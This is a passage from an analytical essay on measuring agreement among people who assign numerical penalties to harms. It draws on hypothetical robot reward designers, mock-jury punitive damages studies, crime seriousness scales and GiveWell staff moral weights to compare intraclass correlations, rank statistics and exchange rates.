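W is 1 because it uses only the order of the penalties, which is the same for every designer. W would still be 1 if C had written −51 or −1,000,000,000 for the broken arm. The ICCs and alpha use the sizes of the penalties, so C's penalty for the broken arm dominates them. The designers are at most 45 points apart on an insult, a lie or a bruise, but 990 points apart on a broken arm.

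The ICCs of the penalties as written are low partly because the designers used different units. A's and B's penalties differ only in unit, but their consistency ICC is just 0.20. After taking logarithms, their consistency ICC is 1, as it should be, and their absolute-agreement ICC is 0.28.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both ICCs, because a gap between them indicates that some raters score systematically higher than others. This is good advice, but it assumes that differences between raters are additive. For the penalties as written, both ICCs are 0.08, which suggests no systematic difference, even though each of B's penalties is ten times A's. The gap appears only when the ICCs are calculated from the logarithms of the penalties.

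Which ICC we want depends on how the robot will use the numbers. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for picking out the most and least attractive faces in a set of photographs, but selecting every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. To learn whether designers agree about exchange rates among harms, the consistency ICC of the logarithms is a sensible choice. If the company has already fixed the reward for a delivery at 8 points, B's factor of ten changes what the robot does, and we should use absolute agreement.

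Logarithms have drawbacks too. A step from 1 to 10 counts as much as a step from 100 to 1,000, though the larger step may matter far more to the robot's total score. They also don't work for an outcome with a reward of zero, or for a list that mixes rewards and penalties.

Liljequist and colleagues note that researchers often regard an ICC above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, but add that the standard should depend on the use. Any fixed threshold is also a problem because whoever draws up the list of outcomes can raise or lower the ICC.

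### A wide range of outcomes raises the ICC

Nearly everyone thinks killing someone is worse than insulting them. If a list includes both, that shared view adds to the variance between outcomes and raises the ICC, even if the designers disagree about everything in between.

With logarithms, the variance between the four harms is 0.44, and the designers' disagreements add 0.23 and 0.25. Suppose we replace the list with one that runs from a rude remark to a massacre, so that the variance between outcomes is 4, and the disagreements stay the same size. The absolute-agreement ICC rises from 0.48 to

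4 / (4 + 0.23 + 0.25) = 0.89

The agreement coefficient would be only 0.17 for a list of harms of similar seriousness, with a variance of 0.1 between them. In all three cases, two designers' penalties for the same harm typically differ by a factor of about ten.

*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) reports that people's judgments of faces were partly shared and partly personal, and that the shared part was larger when the faces were more diverse. Judgments of how masculine a face looked were mostly shared, while judgments of how trustworthy it looked were mostly personal. I would guess that people's judgments of how bad a lie is are also mostly personal.

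A study of moral rewards should report the typical ratio between two designers' numbers for the same outcome, as well as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Calculating the ICC separately for minor and serious harms would also help, because a robot will more often have to choose between two harms of similar gravity than between a minor harm and a serious one.

### High correlations can hide different exchange rates

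Many researchers report the Pearson correlation between pairs of raters, which can be high even when the raters disagree substantially. The correlation is 0.93 between A's and C's penalties and 0.99 between the logarithms of those penalties. But their exchange rates between a broken arm and an insult differ by a factor of 100, and their robots make different choices on the staircase.

The correlation is high even though C's logarithms rise about three times as steeply as A's, because correlation doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. C's penalties are very roughly the cubes of A's, and cubing can turn modest ratios between penalties into enormous ones.

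Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found that they had misinterpreted correlations in their earlier analysis. Three Bangla speakers had scored, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight AI systems captured the emotion of a sentence. The correlations between pairs of raters were about 0.17, which Sadab and Sakhawat had interpreted as low but positive agreement. But the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and correlation doesn't reflect differences in how high or low raters score overall. Krippendorff's alpha for the three was 0.014, which means almost no agreement. For one pair with a correlation of 0.166, alpha was −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

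### The reliability of an average

Averaging several designers' numbers gives a more reliable figure than asking one designer. If *r* is the reliability of a single designer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* designers:

R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A reliability of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the variance comes from the outcomes and the other 60 per cent is unwanted. Averaging five designers' rewards leaves the 40 unchanged and divides the 60 by five, which gives 12. The reliability of the average is 40 / (40 + 12), or about 0.77. Reaching 0.9 would take fourteen designers.

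This means that another panel of five would probably arrive at similar averages, even though the designers on each panel disagree as much as ever. With enough people, the average can be reliable even if individuals hardly agree. At a single-rater reliability of 0.1, the average of fifty raters has a reliability of 0.85. So when a study reports an ICC, we need to know whether it applies to one rater or to the average. Sadab and Sakhawat report both, 0.116 for one rater and 0.282 for the average of three, and the formula converts the first figure exactly into the second.

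Adding outcomes to the list cannot always replace adding designers. In a study of essay marking, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a single human marker could reach the target reliability if students answered at least four prompts of each type. But Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that their three raters could never rank eight AI systems with a reliability of 0.8, however many sentences they scored. The raters disagreed about which systems were better, and averaging out that kind of disagreement requires more raters.

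Sadab and Sakhawat estimated that 27 raters would be enough, but this may well be too optimistic. The mean square was 20.25 for the raters' disagreements about systems and 11.85 for the systems. The formulas for variance components subtract the first number from the second, which gives a negative result, so there may be no real difference between the systems for a larger panel to detect.

The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that the designers' errors are independent. Errors that designers share, perhaps because they took the same course or copied the same paper, do not cancel out, and they look like agreement. Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in single ratings reflects how bad the outcomes are, 20 per cent is error that all the designers share, and 40 per cent is each designer's own error. A researcher comparing designers would measure a reliability of 0.6 and calculate 0.88 for an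 average of five. But averaging five ratings reduces only the individual error, from 40 parts to 8, so 40 of the remaining 68 parts, or 59 per cent, reflect how bad the outcomes are. Adding more designers with the same training could not raise that above 67 per cent.

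## Judging wrongs and setting penalties: what the punishment studies found

American juries regularly do something close to what Ana, Ben and Carol did. When a jury finds that a company has wrongfully injured a customer, it sets compensation for the harm. In most states it may then add punitive damages, a further sum to punish the company and deter others. The jurors have to turn their view of how badly the company behaved into an amount of money, with no standard list of amounts and often no maximum.

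### An experiment with 899 Texans

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied how well people judge wrongs and set penalties. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid each of them $35. They wrote ten short cases in which a customer sues a firm over a personal injury and the firm already owes $200,000 in compensation. They made 28 versions in all by varying the size of the firm and, in four of the cases, the severity of the injury. Each participant judged one version of each case. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) summarizes the study in less technical terms and considers what the findings mean for the law.

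Each participant answered only one of three questions:

- How outrageous was the firm's behaviour, from 0 to 6?
- How severely should the firm be punished, from 0 to 6?
- How much should the firm pay in punitive damages, in dollars?

To test whether a second jury would reach the same result as the first, the researchers simulated juries. For each of the 28 versions, a computer drew twelve people's answers at random and took the median, or middle answer, as the verdict. It then drew a fresh jury for every version, and the researchers correlated the two sets of verdicts. Over many repetitions, the typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment and 0.42 for dollars. In the case of Joan, a severely injured plaintiff suing a large firm, most simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

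Panels of twelve agree with one another much better than individuals do. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) report that differences between the cases accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in individual answers for outrage, 49 per cent for punishment and 6 per cent for dollars. These shares are in effect absolute-agreement ICCs. The Spearman-Brown formula converts them into reliabilities of 0.83, 0.92 and 0.43 for an average of twelve people, close to the figures for the simulated juries. Sunstein and colleagues' claim that moral judgments are "remarkably widely shared" is therefore true of panels. Among individuals, about half the variation in punishment ratings and more than two-thirds of the variation in outrage ratings comes from something other than the case.

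The three questions also measured different things. A worse injury didn't make the firm's behaviour seem more outrageous, but it slightly raised the punishment ratings and raised the average award from about $728,000 to $1,171,000. The size of the firm affected neither rating, but large firms had to pay about $1,010,000 on average and medium-sized ones $526,000, presumably because it takes more money to hurt a large firm. A designer who writes −50 next to "the robot bruises someone" could similarly be recording how bad the act is, how bad its result is, or how large a penalty it would take to change the robot's behaviour. Two designers with the same moral views can therefore write different numbers if they are answering different questions.

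### Scaling without a modulus

Sunstein and colleagues explain the scatter in dollar amounts with an idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. In a typical loudness experiment, the experimenter plays a tone, calls it 10, and asks listeners to number other tones in proportion. The 10 is the modulus, and if the experimenter doesn't supply one, each listener picks their own. One listener may call the first tone 200 and another 10. If the first listener then calls a louder tone 500, the second will probably call it about 25, because listeners tend to preserve the ratios between tones.

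The researchers argue that people have more freedom in how they use a dollar scale than a 0-to-6 scale, which has labels at both ends. The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody tells jurors how much to award for a typical wrong.

If differences in modulus cause the scatter, removing each person's modulus should eliminate much of it. Kahneman and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. They took logarithms of the awards, which turns a difference in modulus into a fixed gap, just as it turned designer B's factor of ten into plus 1, and keeps a few enormous awards from dominating the results. They also ranked each person's answers from lowest to highest, which removes the modulus entirely. The table shows how much of the variance came from the cases after each change.

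| Question | Answers as given | Logarithms | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | not reported | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | not reported | 58% |
| Dollars | 6% | 42% | 51% |

Once ranked, the dollar awards distinguish between cases nearly as well as the punishment ratings do. This is good evidence that people who named very different sums were often expressing similar views.

Differences in modulus can't explain all the variation, though. Ranks are unaffected by modulus, yet 49 per cent of their variance still doesn't come from the cases, because people put the cases in different orders. Each participant judged each case only once, so we can't tell how much of this was lasting disagreement and how much was inconsistency in each person's own judgments. The increase in the share of variance due to the cases, from 42 per cent for logarithms to 51 per cent for ranks, is also fairly small.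 If we treat the ranks as a stand-in for logarithms with each person's general level removed, the increase implies that general level accounts for a little under a fifth of the variance in the logarithms. This estimate is rough, partly because some people awarded nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so the 42 per cent depends on how the researchers handled those answers.

The modulus seems to have mattered more in an earlier study by Kahneman and Ritov, in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum responded to up to 19 of 37 public problems, most of them environmental. Some said how much they would pay towards a solution. Differences between the problems accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in these sums, 8 per cent after taking logarithms and 23 per cent after ranking. Most of the variation in the logarithms therefore arose because some people generally offered more than others. But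 even with ranks, people agreed far less about which problems deserved money than the Texans did about which firms deserved punishment.

### Is the modulus arbitrary?

Someone who awards ten times as much as their neighbour in every case may simply have picked a different modulus, which would mean nothing, or may really be ten times as severe, which would be a moral disagreement. Kahneman and colleagues reasoned that real severity should be related to other facts about the person. They found no significant correlation between the size of a person's awards and either the person's background or the importance the person said they gave to malice or to the victim's injury. They concluded that the differences may be largely arbitrary, but conceded that they lacked the data to say to what extent.

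A more direct test is to supply a modulus and see whether people converge. Michael Saks and colleagues did something similar with awards for pain and suffering. They told some participants the average award for the type of injury, the usual range, or the awards in four similar cases. Sunstein and colleagues report that the participants' awards then varied much less. This fits the modulus account, but it would also happen if people copied the figures they were shown. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it occurs even with irrelevant numbers. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people's estimates of how many doctors the local phone book listed correlated with the last four digits of their social security numbers.

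To get round the problem, Sunstein and colleagues suggest letting jurors rate the case from 0 to 6 and using a formula to convert the rating into dollars. They fitted such a formula to their whole sample. In 25 of the 28 versions, converted ratings came closer to the sample's median award than dollar verdicts did, and in the typical version the dollar verdicts' error was more than twice as large. The same could be done with penalties for a robot, but then whoever chooses the formula, rather than the people giving the ratings, would decide how many harms rated 3 are as bad as one rated 6.

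Exxon paid for these experiments while it was appealing against punitive damages of $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though the researchers state that the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions. Vidmar, of Duke Law School, disputed the case for legal reform that Sunstein, Schkade and three co-authors based on such research in a 2002 book. Real awards may also be more predictable than experimental ones. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that the facts of a case predict the logarithm of a real award reasonably well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this, but reply that the parties live "in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". The same is true of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adds up points and not their logarithms, so a single penalty that is a hundred times too large can dominate its behaviour.

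### Comparing harms of different kinds

People in the Texas experiment judged their first case before seeing the other nine, and they tended to place it nearer the middle of the 0-to-6 scale. Once they could compare cases, they saw serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder.

Seeing two different kinds of case together can reverse which one people punish more heavily. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 114 people set punitive damages for a business fraud, for an injury to a child caused by a faulty safety cap, or for both. Those who saw only one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Of those who saw both, 75 per cent gave more for the injury, and the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. The researchers think people who see only the fraud compare it with other frauds, among which it seems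 bad, and that people notice how much worse it is to hurt a child only when they see both cases. The compensation, which was $10 million for the fraud and $500,000 for the injury, may also have had an effect.

This matters for lists of moral rewards because they usually mix lies, property damage and injuries. If one engineer sets the penalty for lying and another sets the penalty for injuries months later, their numbers may imply an exchange rate between lies and injuries that both would reject if they saw it.

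### When jurors talk to each other

In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested the effect of discussion, which the simulated jurors never had. They recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 mock juries, nearly all of six people. Each jury considered one of fifteen injury cases. The jurors watched a video, wrote down a private answer and then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. They did this twice for the same case, once in dollars and once on a punishment scale from 0 to 8. Of the 509 juries, 401 reached verdicts on both scales.

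Discussion pushed the punishment ratings towards the extremes. In a case about a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped suddenly, the average rating dropped from 1.36 in private to 1.13 after discussion. In a case about a seaman burned by molten sulphur, it rose from 5.52 to 5.83. Psychologists call this group polarization, and Schkade and colleagues give two standard explanations. A group that leans one way will hear more arguments for that side, and people who want to be seen as holding the group's values adjust their position once they learn where the others stand.

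Dollar awards mostly rose. In the sulphur case, the median went from $1.5 million in private to $10 million after discussion. Schkade and colleagues summarise their result as large awards growing and small ones shrinking, but their medians don't show small awards shrinking. In the five mildest cases, four medians stayed the same and one rose from $75,000 to $100,000. The published version, *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), instead describes a "severity shift" and attributes it to an advantage that arguments for higher sums have in discussion. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) confirms that low awards rose too. One jury's members privately favoured sums from $200,000 to $10 million and agreed on $50 million. Sunstein reports that in 27 per cent of juries the verdict was at least as high as the highest private award (the earlier paper gives 21 per cent).

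Whether discussion made juries more or less consistent depends on the measure. In the case of a child who swallowed a large quantity of allergy medicine, the middle 80 per cent of individuals' private awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million, and the middle 80 per cent of jury awards ran from $1 million to $50 million. The juries' range is about five times as wide in dollars but narrower as a ratio, because the top is 50 times the bottom for juries and 200 times for individuals.

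Schkade and colleagues focus on the dollar amounts and conclude that discussion makes awards more erratic. In their figures for the logarithms of the awards, differences between the cases account for 31 per cent of the variance in private awards and 54 per cent in jury awards, so a jury is more consistent than one person. But by the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging six private answers should have raised the share to about 73 per cent, so discussion appears to have produced less agreement than averaging would have.

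The correlation between different juries' verdicts on the same cases was 0.69 for the ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. Schkade and colleagues square the second figure and infer that 94 per cent of the variation in awards is noise. This overstates the noise, because the correlation between two equally noisy sets of verdicts gives the share of variance that the cases account for without squaring. Their direct estimate of that share was 10 per cent.

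Agreeing on a rating first did not help juries agree on a sum. Among juries that chose a rating of 4, labelled "substantial" punishment, the middle 80 per cent of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and one jury awarded $100 million. A team of designers could therefore agree that deception is serious and still write penalties that differ by a factor of 25.

### Seriousness scales for crimes

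Criminologists have been asking people to put numbers on crimes since the 1960s. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang produced the best-known scale in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They used magnitude estimation, the method from the loudness experiments. Judges, police officers and students read short descriptions of offences and gave each a number. An offence twice as serious was supposed to get a number twice as large. Sellin and Wolfgang averaged the answers and derived weights from them, such as 1 for a minor injury, 7 for an injury requiring a hospital stay and 26 for a death. A crime's score is the sum of the weights for everything that happened in it.

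Under these weights, a death is as bad as 26 minor injuries. I doubt many of the raters would have accepted that exchange rate if asked about it directly. Wolfgang later led a much larger survey, the National Survey of Crime Severity, which gave its respondents a modulus, or reference score, of 10 for the theft of a bicycle.

Researchers often found that different groups' average scores matched closely, and some took this as proof that society agrees about crime. The sociologist Terance Miethe objected in 1982 that averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals.

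Sunstein and colleagues averaged the punishment ratings in the Texas data within each demographic group and compared the groups across the 28 versions. Men's and women's averages correlated at 0.974, black and white participants' at 0.975, and the median for all such comparisons was 0.99. Group averages can agree this closely even though only 49 per cent of the variance in individual ratings came from the cases, because each average combines many people's ratings. About 107 people answered each question about each version, so men and women numbered roughly fifty each. If a single person's reliability is 0.49, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.98 for an average of fifty.

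The high correlations show that men and women, or black and white Texans, don't disagree systematically about which cases are worse. (Women were somewhat more severe overall, by about half a point for outrage and a third of a point for punishment.) Sunstein and colleagues make this point about systematic disagreement in a footnote, where they also accept that people within each group vary considerably. Group averages therefore can't show whether three particular designers would agree.

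### Twenty-four crimes in order

The legal scholar Paul Robinson wants criminal punishment to follow the public's sense of what offenders deserve, which is possible only if the public agrees. In 2007, Robinson and Robert Kurzban therefore asked people to rank 24 short scenarios by how much punishment the offender, John, deserved. In one of the mildest, John takes two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, and in the worst he kidnaps, rapes and murders a child. In *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013), Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein report that Kendall's coefficient for these rankings was 0.88. Robinson and Kurzban called the agreement "astounding".

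Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman objected in 2010 that the choice of scenarios produced much of this agreement. The stories describe plain theft, fraud and violence, without the social detail that divides people in real disputes such as those over self-defence or date rape. Robinson and Kurzban can reply that they claimed consensus only about a core of physical aggression, theft and deception. Their own article reports significant disagreement over where to rank drug possession, prostitution, abortion and a third theft, among others.

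The reply is fair within limits, but it makes the finding less useful for designing rewards. A robot's designers already know that murder is worse than taking a pie. A list that ranges from one to the other will also produce a high coefficient almost regardless of what people think about the cases in between, for the same reason that a wide range of harms raises an ICC.

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's Study 1 provides a way to check this. It presented twelve of the 24 scenarios to 530 people online in six pairs, mostly of similar seriousness. The 264 people who read the original wording reproduced Robinson and Kurzban's order, with a coefficient of 0.836. But in four of the six pairs, between 20 and 25 per cent of them thought the lower-ranked offence deserved more punishment. Two of these people picked at random and shown one of those four pairs would disagree roughly a third of the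 time or slightly more.

The other 266 people read versions in which six of the scenarios contained an extra fact, such as a previous offence, an apology or a course of therapy. They agreed with each other almost as well (coefficient 0.816), but often ranked the scenarios differently from the people who read the original wording. With the original wording, 25 per cent thought that stealing a drill deserved more punishment than stealing a microwave. When the scenario added that the drill thief had served time for a similar theft, 81 per cent thought so. The majority view reversed in three of the six pairs, but in neither of the two that involved a killing.

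Robinson holds that people punish according to blame alone, but Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein take these results as evidence that people also consider how dangerous the offender is. Agreement on how to rank offences holds only for a particular description of them. Robinson and Kurzban gave everyone the same facts and no others, whereas designers who each write a penalty for "theft" will fill in the details themselves.

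### The same order but different sentences

In Study 2, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked the same 530 people to choose a punishment for each of the twelve scenarios from thirty options of increasing severity. The options start with no liability, increase from a day to two weeks, two months and terms of years, and end with life imprisonment and the death penalty.

People who had largely agreed on how to rank the cases chose very different sentences. Among those who read the original wording, the average sentence for a man who causes the death of a baby in a car was 12 years, but the range within two standard deviations ran from two weeks to death. For the man who took the pies, that range ran from no liability to four years in prison. In all but the two mildest and two worst scenarios, no more than about a quarter of the participants chose the same option. An earlier study by Alfred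 Blumstein and Jacqueline Cohen (1980) had also found that people agreed on the relative severity of sentences but disagreed on their absolute size.

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein conclude that people agree fairly strongly on how to rank wrongs but only weakly on how much to punish them. I think this is right, but they measure the first with Kendall's coefficient and the second with standard deviations, so the two results aren't comparable. They also calculate the ranges by assuming that answers follow a bell curve, but for the baby's death that curve would extend past the top of the ladder.

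To make the two halves easier to compare, we can estimate an ICC for the sentences from the published averages and standard deviations. If we number the options from 1 to 30, differences between the scenarios account for about 79 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would call good agreement. The figure is this high mostly because the scenarios range from theft to murder. For the six mildest alone (four thefts, a slap and a head-butt), it is only about 16 per cent. So people agree that a murderer should get a far longer sentence than a thief, but they agree little on the sentence for a theft or a minor assault.

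The ladder probably also makes people look more alike than they are. Its steps are uneven. Going from one day to two weeks multiplies the sentence by 14, while going from 14 to 15 years adds only 7 per cent. Like the 0-to-6 scales, it also has a maximum, which limits how far apart people's answers can be.

### Rewards compared with dollar awards

A penalty in a reward function has no such limit. A designer can write −1,000 or −1,000,000 for a death, and the task provides no basis for deciding which is more reasonable. We should therefore expect penalties that designers choose from scratch to vary as widely as the Texans' dollar awards did, even if the designers have similar moral views. Comparing their raw numbers would tell us little about whether they agree morally.

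Unlike a firm, which has to pay the actual sum, an agent may respond only to relative sizes. If one designer sets the entire reward function, including the points for ordinary work, the scatter from arbitrary moduli is harmless, but the disagreement that remained after ranking is not. Ranks also miss differences in exchange rates like those between C and the other two designers. The researchers reported only ranks and uncorrected logarithms. To measure those differences, they would have needed a statistic such as the consistency ICC of the logarithms, which shows how well people's ratios agree once each person's general level is removed.

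If the company has already fixed the reward for a delivery at 8 points, each designer's modulus does affect the robot's behaviour. But a designer who knows about the 8 points before writing any penalties also has a reference point that the jurors lacked, though it may not help much. Sunstein and colleagues point out that jurors who knew only that a reckless act causing minimal harm was worth $200 would probably still be at a loss in most punitive damages cases, because the example is so far from the cases they have to judge. A delivered parcel is at least as far from a broken arm. Designers would probably find it easier to start with a harm in the middle of their list, such as a bruise, and agree on its penalty before setting the others.

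## Professionals who assigned values to lives and projects independently

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar. Some of these charities prevent deaths and others give cash to poor families, so GiveWell compares them by assigning each good outcome a number, which it calls a moral weight. For several years, GiveWell's own staff chose the numbers, each filling in a column of a spreadsheet.

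GiveWell (2017) said it wanted to include other people's values, especially those of the people its charities help, but that little information about those values existed. Outsiders were often reluctant to make such judgments. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), most of the donors it asked preferred to defer to its conclusions. When an interviewer asked the development economist Esther Duflo whether money was better spent on cash or on bed nets against malaria, she called this a judgment "I'm not prepared to make". The staff's numbers therefore come from people who were unusually willing to put a value on a life and who thought about such questions for a living.

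### The staff's values

One of these spreadsheets, the *Personal Values Sheet*, has no date, but other documents place it in 2017, probably around the middle of the year. Three of its rows give values for a year without obstetric fistula, an injury from prolonged labour that leaves a woman incontinent. GiveWell was studying fistula surgery at the time, and its *Surgery to Repair Obstetric Fistula* (2017), published in June, mentions a preliminary model that used individuals' moral valuations. In August, the research organisation IDinsight (2017) used a range supplied by GiveWell, 0.254 to 0.659, that exactly matches one person's column. The sheet must also be older than the release notes from the end of the year, in which GiveWell (2017) dropped the name "Personal values" and deleted a row that the sheet still has.

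The sheet has columns for nine people. One column is identical to the default values, so we will set it aside for now. The other eight people valued averting the death of a child under five at 8 to 80, a tenfold range. But they weren't using the same unit. They also valued doubling one person's consumption for a year, which roughly means letting someone very poor live on twice as much. Three people valued this at 1, and the other five valued it at between 0.23 and 0.50.

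The punishment studies had the same modulus problem, but here we can remove it by dividing each person's value for a child's death by their value for doubled consumption. This gives an exchange rate in years of doubled consumption per child's life saved.

| Staff member | Averting a child's death | Doubling consumption for a year | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.27 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.30 | 33 |
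| 3 | 36 | 1.00 | 36 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.50 | 62 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.23 | 65 |
| 7 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.50 | 100 |

The exchange rates run from 30 to 100, so a shared unit reduces the tenfold range to about 3.4-fold. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms falls from 0.83 to 0.44, so two of these people picked at random typically differ by a factor of about 3.2 before the division and 1.9 after it.

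Comparing the raw numbers can be misleading. Staff members 4 and 8 both wrote 50 for a child's death, but their exchange rates differ by a factor of two. Staff member 6 wrote 15 and staff member 3 wrote 36, but staff member 6 values the child's life more highly relative to income.

The sheet shows rounded figures, so the exchange rates are approximate. Staff member 1's values of 8 and 0.27 are consistent with any rate between about 27 and 32. The rounding hardly affects the comparison.

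### Disagreement that a shared unit leaves

The table shows the same calculation for the other outcomes on the sheet, giving the eight people's range for each, with the standard deviation of the logarithms in brackets. For fistula, it uses their best guesses.

| Outcome averted | Values as written | Divided by the value of doubled consumption |
|---|---|---|
| A year of fistula | 0.34 to 2 (0.64) | 0.68 to 2 (0.38) |
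| Death of a child under five | 8 to 80 (0.83) | 30 to 100 (0.44) |
| Death of someone five or older | 30 to 120 (0.55) | 72 to 261 (0.45) |

For the deaths of older people, using the shared unit barely narrows the range, from 4-fold to 3.6-fold. The three people who gave doubled consumption the lowest values, 0.30 or less, also valued an older person's death at three or four times a young child's. The other five put it at 1.2 to 2 times. In the raw numbers, the three people's small units partly offset the higher relative value they gave older people, so the disagreement became clear only after dividing by the unit.

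We can also estimate how much of the disagreement was about units by applying the variance component formulas to the logarithms of people's values for all four outcomes. About 73 per cent of the variance between people's values for the same outcome comes from level differences, and the other 27 per cent mixes pattern differences and error. The consistency ICC is 0.98, mostly because the outcomes range from a year of extra income to a death. When the calculation includes only doubled consumption and a year without fistula, the ICC is 0.23.

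The eight staff members disagreed about the order of only two outcomes, a year without fistula and a year of doubled consumption. Five valued the year without fistula more, two valued it less and one valued them equally. All eight valued an older person's life above a young child's, and both lives far above either of those outcomes.

The eight people in the sheet disagreed about as much when comparing one death with another as when comparing a death with an income. The ratio between the value of an older person's life and a young child's has a standard deviation, in logarithms, of 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the ratio between a child's life and income. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but designers shouldn't assume that they will agree on how to weigh harms against each other just because they are all harms.

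Disagreement about why death is bad could by itself explain differences of this size. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* calculated the value of preventing a young child's death relative to doubling consumption under two theories. The ratio is 154 under deprivationism, which measures the badness of a death by the good life it takes away, and 33 under the time-relative interest account, which gives less weight to a future that the person is only weakly connected to, as a baby is. The first ratio is 4.7 times the second, while the highest ratio among the eight staff members was 3.4 times the lowest. GiveWell reports that its staff considered factors such as how personhood develops and how much grief a death causes at different ages, so they may well have disagreed about this same question.

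### The ninth column

The ninth person's column gives 0.14 for a child's death and 0.02 for doubled consumption, an exchange rate of 7. Every entry matches the one in the column headed "Anyone", which held default values for readers to replace with their own. The ninth person may never have filled in the column, or GiveWell may have used this person's values as the defaults.

| | Eight people | All nine |
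|---|---|---|
| Range of raw values for a child's death | 10-fold | 570-fold |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 0.83 | 1.92 |
| Range of exchange rates | 3.4-fold | 14-fold |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Rounding matters much more here, because 0.02 could stand for anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the ninth exchange rate could be anywhere from 5.4 to 9.7. Throughout that range, a shared unit removes most of the apparent disagreement, with or without the ninth column. How much disagreement remains depends heavily on whether one person meant what is written on the sheet.

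### How independent were the staff?

The eight people worked in the same small organisation, read the same research and entered their values in a spreadsheet that their colleagues could see. For fistula, at least five of them seem to have started from the same published figure, a severity score of 0.338 from the 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm done worldwide by each disease and injury. Three people entered exactly 0.338, and two more entered simple multiples of it, such as 0.507, which is one and a half times as much.

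The numbers still have some use, because someone who triples a published figure has exercised judgment. But eight people with no common source would probably have disagreed more. The same caution applies to the figures for deaths, because the staff could consult GiveWell's research on the values that governments and other organisations use.

The choice of a common unit also matters. A forum comment under the heading *What is the difference between the deprivationist view and the QALY-equivalent of saving a 5-year old's life?* describes the staff's entries for 2016, when they stated the value of a young child's life directly in years of healthy life. Their answers ranged from 3 to 26, with a median of 8.25, so the highest was almost nine times the lowest even though everyone used the same unit from the start. The question and some of the staff had changed by 2017, so we can't say how much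 of the difference between the two years is due to the unit.

### Where the staff would split

A charity evaluator's staff don't need to agree on an exchange rate if they all choose the same programme. Suppose one programme averts young children's deaths, another doubles people's consumption, and neither has any other effect. A staff member should prefer the first if averting a death costs less than their exchange rate times the cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The table shows how the eight would vote.

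| Cost of averting a death ÷ cost of doubling one person's consumption | Avert deaths | Raise incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 3 |
| 55 | 4 | 4 |
| 70 | 2 | 6 |
| 110 | 0 | 8 |

Their disagreement affects the choice only when the cost ratio is between 30 and 100, and they split evenly at any ratio from 50 to 62.

In 2017, GiveWell estimated that it cost about $7,000 to avert a young child's death with bed nets and about $1,200 to double a household's consumption for a year with cash. If a household has five people, averting a death costs about 29 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, and all eight staff members would choose the nets, though one would only narrowly prefer them. If it has six people, the ratio is 35, and two of the eight would choose cash. Whether a moral disagreement changes which program people choose can therefore depend on a fact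 like household size.

At more recent costs, the eight would clearly have chosen to prevent deaths over giving cash. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* roughly estimated in 2025 that $10,000 could double the consumption of about fifteen very poor people for a year or prevent the deaths of two children from malaria. Preventing one death therefore costs about 7.5 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The ninth person might have chosen the cash, but their rate of 7 is too heavily rounded to tell.

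GiveWell's actual models are more complicated, because most programmes have several effects. For example, preventing malaria in children also seems to raise their incomes later. In 2017, GiveWell tested how much its staff's values mattered by substituting weights closer to those used by governments and the World Health Organization. Its estimates for two deworming charities stayed at about ten and eight times the value of giving cash. The estimate for Malaria Consortium, whose programme mainly saves very young children, rose from about three times the value of cash to about five. The estimate for antiretroviral therapy, which mainly extends the lives of adults with HIV, fell from about twice the value of cash to about half. The staff's weights mattered most for programmes that mainly benefited one age group, because the staff differed most from the standard weights in how they valued people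 of different ages.

### From several columns to one number

GiveWell ran its model separately with each staff member's values and used the median result for each charity to guide its recommendations, without trying to make the staff agree. GiveWell's *Notes on how to engage with our cost-effectiveness analysis* (2019) explained how readers could pick a staff member's name from a menu to see the results with that person's values.

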